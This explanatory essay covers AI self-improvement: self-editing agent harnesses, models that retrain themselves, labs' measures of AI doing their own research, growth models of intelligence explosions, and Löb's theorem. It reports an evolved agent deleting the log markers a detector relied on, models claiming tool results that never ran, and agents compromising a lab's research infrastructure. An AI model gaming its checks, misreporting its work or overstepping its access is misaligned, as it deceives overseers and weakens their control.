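After about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0% for the first one. SWE-bench gives an agent a real software project with a reported bug and checks whether its repair works. On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains came from mundane improvements. Later agents could view part of a file, replace one piece of text without rewriting everything around it, and make several attempts at a task before a model picked the best.

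In one comparison, the researchers had the original agent do all the editing, so that it improved other agents but never itself. Scores rose early on, but the gains then tapered off. This is some evidence that later agents in the full version had become better at the benchmark and also at editing agents, which would make the loop recursive. The comparison does not show whether such gains compound over longer runs. In a second comparison, the researchers kept no archive and always built on the latest working version, and a single bad edit held back every version after it.

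SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. The final agent's score of 50.0% is therefore a poor measure of its ability to repair software. The comparison between the first and last agents is more reliable because both used the same frozen model and so had the same prior exposure to the problems, although a better harness might also help the model recall more answers. The improvement also appeared on Polyglot, a separate benchmark, where the harness that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% without further changes, twice the original's score.

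Language models sometimes claim to have used a tool when they have not, for example by writing out the results of a test that never ran. In a side experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to have the Darwin Gödel Machine fix this fault in itself. They scored its agents with a detector that relied on special markers in the agents' logs. One variant earned a high score by removing the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction to leave the markers alone. This kept the detector from finding the fault but did not fix it.

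The variant need not have intended to deceive. An agent that deleted the markers while tidying the log would have received the same high score as one that deleted them to beat the detector. The detector was vulnerable because it depended on code that the agents could edit. In the main experiments, the researchers kept the scoring and the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive out of the agents' reach. They also saved every edit, so anyone who doubted a score could trace where it came from.

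Later systems have loosened some of these restrictions. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which the same survey describes, judges agents by how productive their whole line of descent is, because an unimpressive parent can have excellent offspring. Hyperagents (2026) probably has the strongest design of the successors. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), it makes the modification procedure itself editable, and its developers report gains in more than one domain. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people had fixed the routine of reading the logs, proposing a feature and implementing it. A system that can rewrite this routine comes closer to improving its ability to improve. But the marker episode is a reason for caution, since overseers can no longer treat a part as fixed once the system can edit it.

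### Changing the weights

The Darwin Gödel Machine never altered its underlying model. Its developers left retraining for future work because it takes so much computing power. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT, describes SEAL, a system that retrains its underlying model on a small scale.

In one experiment, a model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", typically a list of statements that follow from the passage. The software trains a copy of the model on these statements, then tests the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. If the answers improve, an outer round of training makes the model more likely to write similar self-edits. The model answered 33.5% of the questions correctly after training on the passage alone. After two outer rounds, it answered 47.0% correctly when trained on its own self-edits, slightly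 better than when trained on notes by the much larger GPT-4.1.

In SEAL, the model writes the material that changes its weights. But it doesn't inspect the weights or choose which of them to adjust, just as a student who writes revision notes doesn't choose which connections in her brain will strengthen. A fixed scoring rule determines whether each change is accepted. SEAL also tended to forget earlier passages as it learned new ones, which is a serious problem for a system meant to keep updating itself.

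Developers use models to shape training data on a much larger scale. Yang and colleagues describe FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text for training models. Its developers had a Llama model rate web pages for educational value, trained a classifier on the ratings, and used the classifier to select the text. The Llama model only graded pages, but its grades influenced the weights of the models later trained on that text.

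### Successors and chips

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) edits only code, but it affects deeper layers still. People supply a program and an automatic way of scoring it, language models propose changes, and an evolutionary search builds on the programs that score well. Its developers, Novikov and colleagues, reported that it sped up one calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the calculation had taken up only about a twentieth of that time. Because Gemini models proposed the changes, the system slightly sped up the training of its own successors.

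AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips by removing unnecessary bits. The chip's designers checked that the circuit still gave correct results before they accepted it for an upcoming generation. This is a very small part of what an AI system would have to do to produce its own hardware, because a chip contains a great many circuits and factories still have to make it.

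AI systems now also carry out longer stretches of a successor's training. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, Luna, saving researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's 81-page technical report on the models doesn't mention this contribution, so outsiders have little to judge it by.

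Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives more detail about two tests. In the first, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3-fold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold result as a speedup of real training, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code is.

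The second test was closer to research. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem: how well can a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one? The score was

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the floor is the weak supervisor's own performance and the ceiling is that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of roughly $18,000 in computing. They proposed and designed every experiment themselves, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. That limits its practical value, and it also suggests that the agents had partly fitted their solution to the test.

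### How much of the work AI does

Single experiments reveal little about the ordinary work of building a model, most of which happens inside companies. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code added in May 2026 to the shared codebase that the company's systems run on, up from low single digits before February 2025. That figure excludes many scripts and experiments. With those included, Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more.

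Measuring Claude's share of the code in lines leaves out the work of deciding what to build. An engineer who spends a morning on that decision, then has Claude write 2,000 lines, adds nothing to the human share. Anthropic says that engineers still direct and review the work, and that Claude's largest remaining weakness is judgement in choosing goals. It reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they merge, so AI has taken over some of the checking as well as the writing.

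In September the company published a measure closer to the question, in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rates research and development tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from automation level 0 (AL0), where AI takes no part, to level 5, where it works with complete autonomy. The upper levels matter most here:

- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI does large portions of a task under close human direction.
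- **AL4, "leads":** AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises.
- **AL5:** AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use without human involvement.

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" (AL4) less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the August work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3, and none was at AL5. At AL4, a person still sets the task, supervises it and can refuse the result, so Claude does not decide what a project is for the way a project leader normally would.

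People rarely approve each step an AI agent takes. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before it was taken and blocked about one decision in 47,000. People looked at only about 50 high-priority cases a week from a second monitoring system.

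Anthropic concedes that the index has weaknesses. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentions the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work by AI. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, so the figure could shift if staff described their work differently. That probably doesn't explain all of a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, but the exact figure is less certain than the upward trend.

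In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours.

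Running time is a weak measure of achievement, since an agent can spend eight hours on a dead end. According to the same publication, over six months people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and only a very small fraction of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In the summer, for example, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks after agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

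Staff surveys are another way to estimate the effect. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees in its research teams, and the median respondent reported about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Readers have good reason to discount such answers. METR (2026), a research non-profit that tests AI systems, found that the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

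METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributes most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, with significant uncertainty. Anthropic's staff told METR that the speedup came mainly from AI assisting people, and less from AI working fully autonomously.

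This is the best outside evidence so far about any of the laboratories, but readers cannot check most of it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help other developers move faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits the qualification "well-specified tasks" when it summarises the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

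### Research without a fixed score

Much research has no score for an agent to raise, so somebody has to decide which hypotheses are worth testing and what would count as an answer, and notice when an approach has failed. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on this kind of work. They gave an agent the central question from each of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

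The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for experiments, its own computer and web access. They completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, grading them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

The logs show that the agents proposed directions much like those of the human authors, but then tested them on small data sets that they had invented or picked by hand, and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. Automated reviews raised many of the objections that the authors later made, and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, so they lacked either the judgement or the persistence to start again. Both papers also broke the conference's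 submission rules, even though the agents had explicit instructions on length.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. The graders might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They repeated the experiment on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness, and got similar results. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so the failure may not last. The test was also hard, because many human researchers fail to get a paper into NeurIPS.

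These results are compatible with the laboratories' figures. Anthropic's agents did very well at supervising a stronger model when they had a score to raise, whereas the agents in the NeurIPS test had to decide for themselves what a good answer was. An "intern" in OpenAI's sense receives well-defined tasks, and METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks. An organisation can work much faster by automating such tasks while people choose the questions. *When AI builds itself* gives a small example of the same difference. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and a Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's next step in 64% of them. At 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time.

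### How much of this is intentional

The Darwin Gödel Machine best fits the definition of intentional self-modification because its agents act on a representation of themselves. They use their own code and records of their own failures to edit that code and do better. But the representation is narrow, because it covers only the harness (the code around the model) and leaves out the frozen model, which provides most of the agents' ability. The agents would also edit another agent's code in much the same way, as the original agent did when the researchers had it edit all the others.

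SEAL is a doubtful case. The model writes its own training material, and the outer training rewards it for material that works, but it can do this without a description of its own weights or weaknesses. AlphaEvolve and the Llama model behind FineWeb-Edu fall outside the definition because they worked on programs and web pages, and people used the results to build later models. Most saved memories also fall outside it because they describe the user or the project.

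Work on successors is the largest category and the hardest to classify. An agent that repairs the training code for the next Claude acts on a detailed representation of that code, and may have text in its context that identifies the project. But the next Claude is a different system, and the agent usually works on one small part of it at someone's request. None of the laboratories' measures separates such work from intentional self-modification. The 26% figure, for example, measures how much of a task Claude carries out, whether or not the task concerns Claude's own design.

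On the available evidence, clearly intentional self-modification does happen, but it is mostly limited to harnesses in research experiments. In the experiments and company programmes described here, people first decided to improve the system's code or its successor. A system at AL5 would make that decision itself, and Anthropic found no such work in any area it measured.

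## When self-improvement speeds up and when it stalls

If AI agents took over a company's research and worked ten times as fast as its staff, progress might become ten times as fast and then stay at that pace. People consider self-improvement more important than other speed-ups because it could compound, with each gain making the next one larger or quicker, as Good expected. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identifies the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using its existing intelligence to improve itself. If those returns fall quickly enough, progress slows even when AI does all the research.

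A single speed-up is easy to mistake for compounding. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, says that development speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. This explains why progress might accelerate while AI's share of the work is rising. Once AI does all of the work, any further acceleration has to come from AI getting better at research.

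### The standard growth model

Economists have a simple model of how research builds on itself, which goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995. Applied to AI, A stands for the quality of the software, for instance how much a system can do with a given amount of computing power, and R stands for research effort:

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to effort. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by only about half, because they duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate from the same effort by about 29%, so the growth rate keeps falling if the research staff stays the same size.

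Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in step with A. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A = c · A^(λ−β).

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if β is greater, growth slows down. The table shows three cases in which λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes 12 months. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

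| β | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.81 | About 2 months | 4.7 years | About 5 years |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | About 6 months | 7.5 years | About 15 years |
| 0.75 | 1.11 | About 31 months | 16.7 years | No limit |

The last column comes from adding up the doubling times. When β = 0.3, the doublings take 12 months, then 9.7, then 7.9 and so on, and infinitely many of them add up to only about 64 months. In the model, A therefore becomes infinite after a little over five years. No real quantity can become infinite, and physical limits would make the model invalid long before then. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the model could still be a good guide for part of the way, just as exponential growth accurately describes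 a young population before food runs short.

In the third case, progress "stalls" only in the sense that it slows down. Ten doublings still make the software about a thousand times better in under 17 years. In the table, a small increase in β, from 0.5 to 0.75, turns acceleration into deceleration, and Ord warns that measurements of AI progress are too rough to predict the outcome near such a borderline.

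He also notes that this kind of model describes an explosion of efficiency, not of intelligence. More and more AI researchers run on the same chips, but none needs to be smarter than the first. In that respect, the model may understate what could happen, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### How long one round takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, somebody has to design a change, train or modify a system, and put that system to work before it can contribute to further improvement. Ord calls the time these steps take the "generation time".

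He proves that A can become infinite by some finite date only if the generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period, and if the gains from those rounds add up without limit. If every round takes at least a week, for example, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite however large the gains become, though it can still grow faster than exponentially.

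Ray Solomonoff's 1985 toy model meets both conditions. AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and every doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the AI researchers. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and computer speed reaches infinity after four years. But there are practical limits to how quickly anyone can manufacture a new generation of chips, however quickly AI researchers can design it.

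Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can redesign its harness in seconds, but better pre-training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of useful changes if the rest stayed the same.

If each round brings one doubling and takes at least a month, the case with β = 0.3 would follow the model for the first twelve doublings, which would take nearly five years. After that, A would double every month, which is ordinary exponential growth at more than 4,000-fold a year. Ord finds a similar sequence plausible, in which growth speeds up while automation shortens the rounds, settles into a fast exponential, and levels off as improvements run out. He adds that a constant speed-up could be dangerous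 by itself, since research at ten times the human pace would produce a decade of progress each year.

### What research needs besides researchers

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the hypothesis that AI could set off an intelligence explosion through better software alone, and notes that sceptics often focus on the limits of hardware. The model can easily include their objection. Research also takes experiments, data and human judgement, which do not double when the software becomes twice as efficient. If R grows only as A^s, with s below 1, progress accelerates only if λs > β. With λ = 0.6, s would have to exceed about 0.83 if β = 0.5, but only 0.5 if β = 0.3.

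Experiments are probably the most serious constraint. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used nine-tenths of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs only a tenth. Nobody knows how far better judgement about which experiments to run can replace computing power, and one attempt to estimate this was inconclusive.

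Training the finished model may also need more chips. There is evidence that algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. If so, AI could discover much better algorithms and gain little from them until its owners had built more data centres. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing, and might have found others if chips had been scarce.

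Whether a shortage of data slows self-improvement depends on the task. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how AI can write mathematics problems in bulk and keep only those whose answers check out, which gives a successor good training material without human help. But no automatic check exists for the quality of a business strategy or a diagnosis, and practice at these tasks may require real cases, which arrive only as fast as they occur. Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic, and suggest that AI systems could overcome a shortage relatively smoothly with data they generate by acting in simulations and in the world.

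AI may also speed up some parts of research but not others. If training has two equally expensive stages and AI keeps making only one of them cheaper, the total cost can never fall by more than half. Progress accelerates for a time, then stalls when the unchanged stage accounts for nearly all the cost, a pattern that Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so they think an acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities, such as optimising code, than across everything a superintelligence would have to do well.

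Any of these quantities can change. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for chips and data. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats software as only one of several feedback loops that could drive AI progress. Loops that involve construction and manufacturing are slower, though, and depend on public consent. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

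### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) is the best-known philosophical case against an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving systems quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad argues that this claim assumes extraordinary growth and so needs extraordinary evidence, which its defenders have not supplied. He also gives reasons to expect slower growth: ideas get harder to find, a process with many parts moves only as fast as its slowest part, and growth eventually meets physical limits. Intelligence may also rise much more slowly than the resources used to increase it, he argues, as when exponential growth in computing power brings only linear gains at chess.

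The objection that ideas get harder to find has good historical support. In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. People who expect an intelligence explosion can accept this, because β already represents it. In the past, more effort meant more people, and better seeds did not produce proportionally more plant breeders. AI research is unusual because the systems it produces can do the research. History therefore shows that β is greater than zero, but the outcome depends on whether β is greater than λ.

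Physical limits are a weaker objection. They rule out infinite growth, which hardly anyone predicts, but they could still allow growth to many orders of magnitude above human ability. The claim Thorstad argues against requires only growth to that level.

The chess example depends on how one measures ability. Ord points out that the Elo scale used for chess ratings is logarithmic. A player who gains the same number of Elo points each year multiplies their odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor each year, so their progress is linear in Elo points but exponential in odds. Ord shows that taking logarithms doesn't change whether growth reaches infinity in finite time. But it does change whether one calls growth exponential, so neither side can establish much from the shape of a single curve.

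Bottlenecks are a harder problem for those who argue that self-improvement will keep speeding up, because AI would have to relieve every important one, and some are in factories and power grids. Thorstad is also right that they bear the burden of proof. Genewein and colleagues, who take superintelligence seriously, cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth (the first two rows of the table) a "strong assumption". They expect friction to slow such growth into an S-shaped curve, but say nobody knows at what point the slowing would begin.

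### The dispute over 2026

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure the self-improvement loop. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if people, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. For this to happen, the product of three quantities must exceed 1.

The first quantity is the return to research, which corresponds to λ/β in the model above. They put it at about 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both been roughly tripling each year. A value of 1 is the borderline between acceleration and deceleration, so whether self-improvement speeds up depends on the other two quantities. The second is how much an improvement in algorithms raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. The third is how much a higher score raises research productivity.

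From these figures they calculate that each additional ECI point must make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, for example, so switching to it needed to raise Anthropic's research output by at least 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8. If output rose fourfold, as its staff reported, the gain was about 9% per point, or about 4% if output only doubled.

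They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, but they stress that the data are poor and that the effect of each point has been growing. The figure for the latest models could therefore be much higher than the average over the whole period.

The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. The figures of Cunningham and colleagues imply that it would have to be a little under twice as strong if staff are right about their output, and about three and a half times as strong if the true gain is twofold. The difference matters for forecasts because a loop that needs to double in strength could do so within a few generations of models.

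The true gain in productivity is hard to measure. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic that coding agents more than double a researcher's output, if each line of code is as good as before. He presents this as his own opinion, and some colleagues disagree with it.

METR's November report on Anthropic is the main evidence that progress has accelerated. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

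METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's recent ones. Mowshowitz notes that the company's document on Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and its later document on Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the Haiku one because it includes models that Anthropic has not released, so the difference does not mean that the pace itself jumped in six weeks. The unreleased models also help to explain why Naam, using public evidence in September, saw no sign of acceleration.

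METR is cautious about its own estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The pace could also rise further as AI automates more research tasks. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it is not confident about this and changed its mind several times during the review. It gave little weight to the informal polls in which staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

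Even a true doubling would not show that the loop can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that progress can be fast without amplifying itself, and that a system can begin to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Anthropic's compute could still have been growing. Nobody has run the test that Cunningham and colleagues' definition calls for, in which outside inputs stay fixed.

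Acceleration can also come from a new technique. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which use a chain of thought. If AI did not discover that technique, the resulting acceleration is not evidence that self-improvement compounds.

By late November the two sides were also arguing about cost. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive, which suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies, in effect, that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. His comparison is strongest for the parts of AI research where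 results can be checked quickly and reliably, as proofs can.

Many forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier after METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and warns against treating that outcome as the baseline.

Better data would narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly on commercial grounds. He was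 concerned about revealing exactly what drives the speed-up. His argument is weaker against publishing the rate of improvement and the generation times, which companies could report without revealing the methods behind them.

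## Can a self-modifying system trust its own changes?

Self-improvement can compound only if a person or an automatic test can tell improvements from changes for the worse. For a small change to a harness, a benchmark score may be enough. Judging a new version is harder when it is smarter than whoever has to approve it. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, explains why. If a system could predict its smarter successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor. MIRI calls this the Vingean principle. A self-improving system therefore has to approve its successor on more abstract grounds.

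People have done this too. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov, the world champion. *Vingean reflection* points out that they ran it anyway because they knew how it searched through possible games and had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively. But Deep Blue had one narrow task, its programmers had written the search themselves, and the worst possible result was a lost chess match.

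*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. The definition applies both to an AI system and its successor and to people deciding whether to rely on an AI system. A system that builds something cleverer than itself therefore faces much the same problem as its own makers did.

### A machine that demands proof

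The strictest way to approve a change is to require a proof that it will help, as the Gödel machine does. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named this design after the logician Kurt Gödel. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, the cost of each computation, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function u, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The machine then works as follows:

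1. The proof searcher runs many short programs that build proofs from the axioms. Each can also propose a rewrite of any part of the machine's code.
2. The machine checks whether a proof has reached a "target theorem" about the proposed rewrite, which has the form u(rewrite now) > u(keep searching).
3. If so, and if there is still time, the machine hands control to the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.
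4. Otherwise the search continues.

The right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of any better rewrite that the search might find later, so the machine doesn't make a small improvement if waiting would be worth more. This is why Schmidhuber calls its changes "globally optimal", given the axioms and the utility function, and assuming the axioms are consistent. The machine doesn't need to calculate either utility exactly. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of its routines is worth the brief time the change takes.

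Nobody has turned the Gödel machine into a practical general-purpose system, partly because of the axioms it needs. To run one in a hospital, its designers would have to state formally how patients and staff might respond to what it does. They could use probabilities, but if the axioms were wrong, the machine could still make a harmful change on the basis of a valid proof.

The search is also far too slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives longer proof-building programs a smaller share of the time. If there are K kinds of instruction, a program of l instructions gets a share of K^(−l). With ten kinds of instruction and a useful program 20 instructions long, the search could take about 10^20 times as long as running that program alone. The method is still optimal in the technical sense used in computer science, which ignores constant factors, because this factor doesn't grow with the difficulty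 of the proof. The machine may later replace its searcher with a faster one, but it has to find the first proof with the original.

Finally, the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and limits on time and memory rule out many more proofs. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either", but people often accept changes on weaker evidence. Developers, for example, release a retrained language model because it did well in tests, without proof that it will be more useful. Zhang and colleagues find that practical self-improving systems have also replaced proof with statistical tests. One, STOP, evaluates changes to its code only by their scores on external benchmarks.

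### Why a reasoner cannot vouch for its equal

A further difficulty arises when the successor also acts on proofs, and more computing power would not remove it. To approve such a successor in general, the present system has to know that whatever the successor proves will be true. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward version conflicts with a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

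Let T be a formal system that includes arithmetic, and let □φ mean "T proves φ". By Löb's theorem,

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Suppose that a program controlling a waterworks is to hand control to a faster successor, and that both reason in the formal system T. The successor will open a sluice only after proving S, the statement that opening it won't flood the town. The present program can't predict which proofs the successor will find, so it tries to prove in advance that if T proves S, then S is true (□S → S). But T proves this only if it also proves S. The program can therefore show that the successor's proof would be reliable only if it could already prove, without the successor, that opening the sluice is safe.

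The theorem is surprising because □φ → φ looks harmless, and its proof is short. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) names the three assumptions behind it, apart from the existence of sentences that refer to themselves:

- **Necessitation:** if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- **Axiom K:** □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), so T knows that its proofs can be combined.
- **Axiom 4:** □φ → □□φ, so T knows that whatever it proves, it also proves to be provable.

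Now take a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ", or L ↔ (□L → φ), and assume that T proves □φ → φ. The argument runs:

1. By the definition of L, necessitation and axiom K, T proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
2. Axiom 4 supplies □L → □□L, so T proves □L → □φ.
3. Together with the assumption □φ → φ, this gives □L → φ.
4. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. By necessitation T proves □L, and step 3 then gives φ.

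These steps work even if φ is false. If the program trusted its successor about every statement, that trust would cover "2 + 2 = 5", so T would prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Since T also proves that 2 + 2 ≠ 5, it would be inconsistent and could prove anything. A proof about one harmless sluice does not cause this inconsistency, but the blanket trust that a self-improving system would ideally have is impossible.

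The problem extends beyond mathematics. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief also become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences. According to the paper, most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rest on one of these logics. The same argument applies to an idealised believer that is certain it never believes a contradiction, with φ as the contradiction.

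### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is to let each system trust only systems that reason in a weaker theory. The weakest theory, T₀, is ordinary arithmetic. T₁ is T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. A system that reasons in T₁₀₀ can trust a successor that reasons in T₉₉. The successor may be much faster and better informed, but it can trust one generation fewer. After a hundred generations, the successor reasons in T₀ and can't trust another successor in this way.

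Another solution is to let the successor reason but not act. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) observes that accepting one particular judgement is easier than affirming every judgement the successor might make. At the waterworks, the old program can check the successor's proof about the sluice line by line, then open the sluice itself. Checking a proof is usually far quicker than finding one. For a single self-modifying machine, the paper suggests that this could mean forbidding changes to certain parts of the code. However, every decision has to wait for the weaker system, and the arrangement works only for decisions that come with a proof that system can check.

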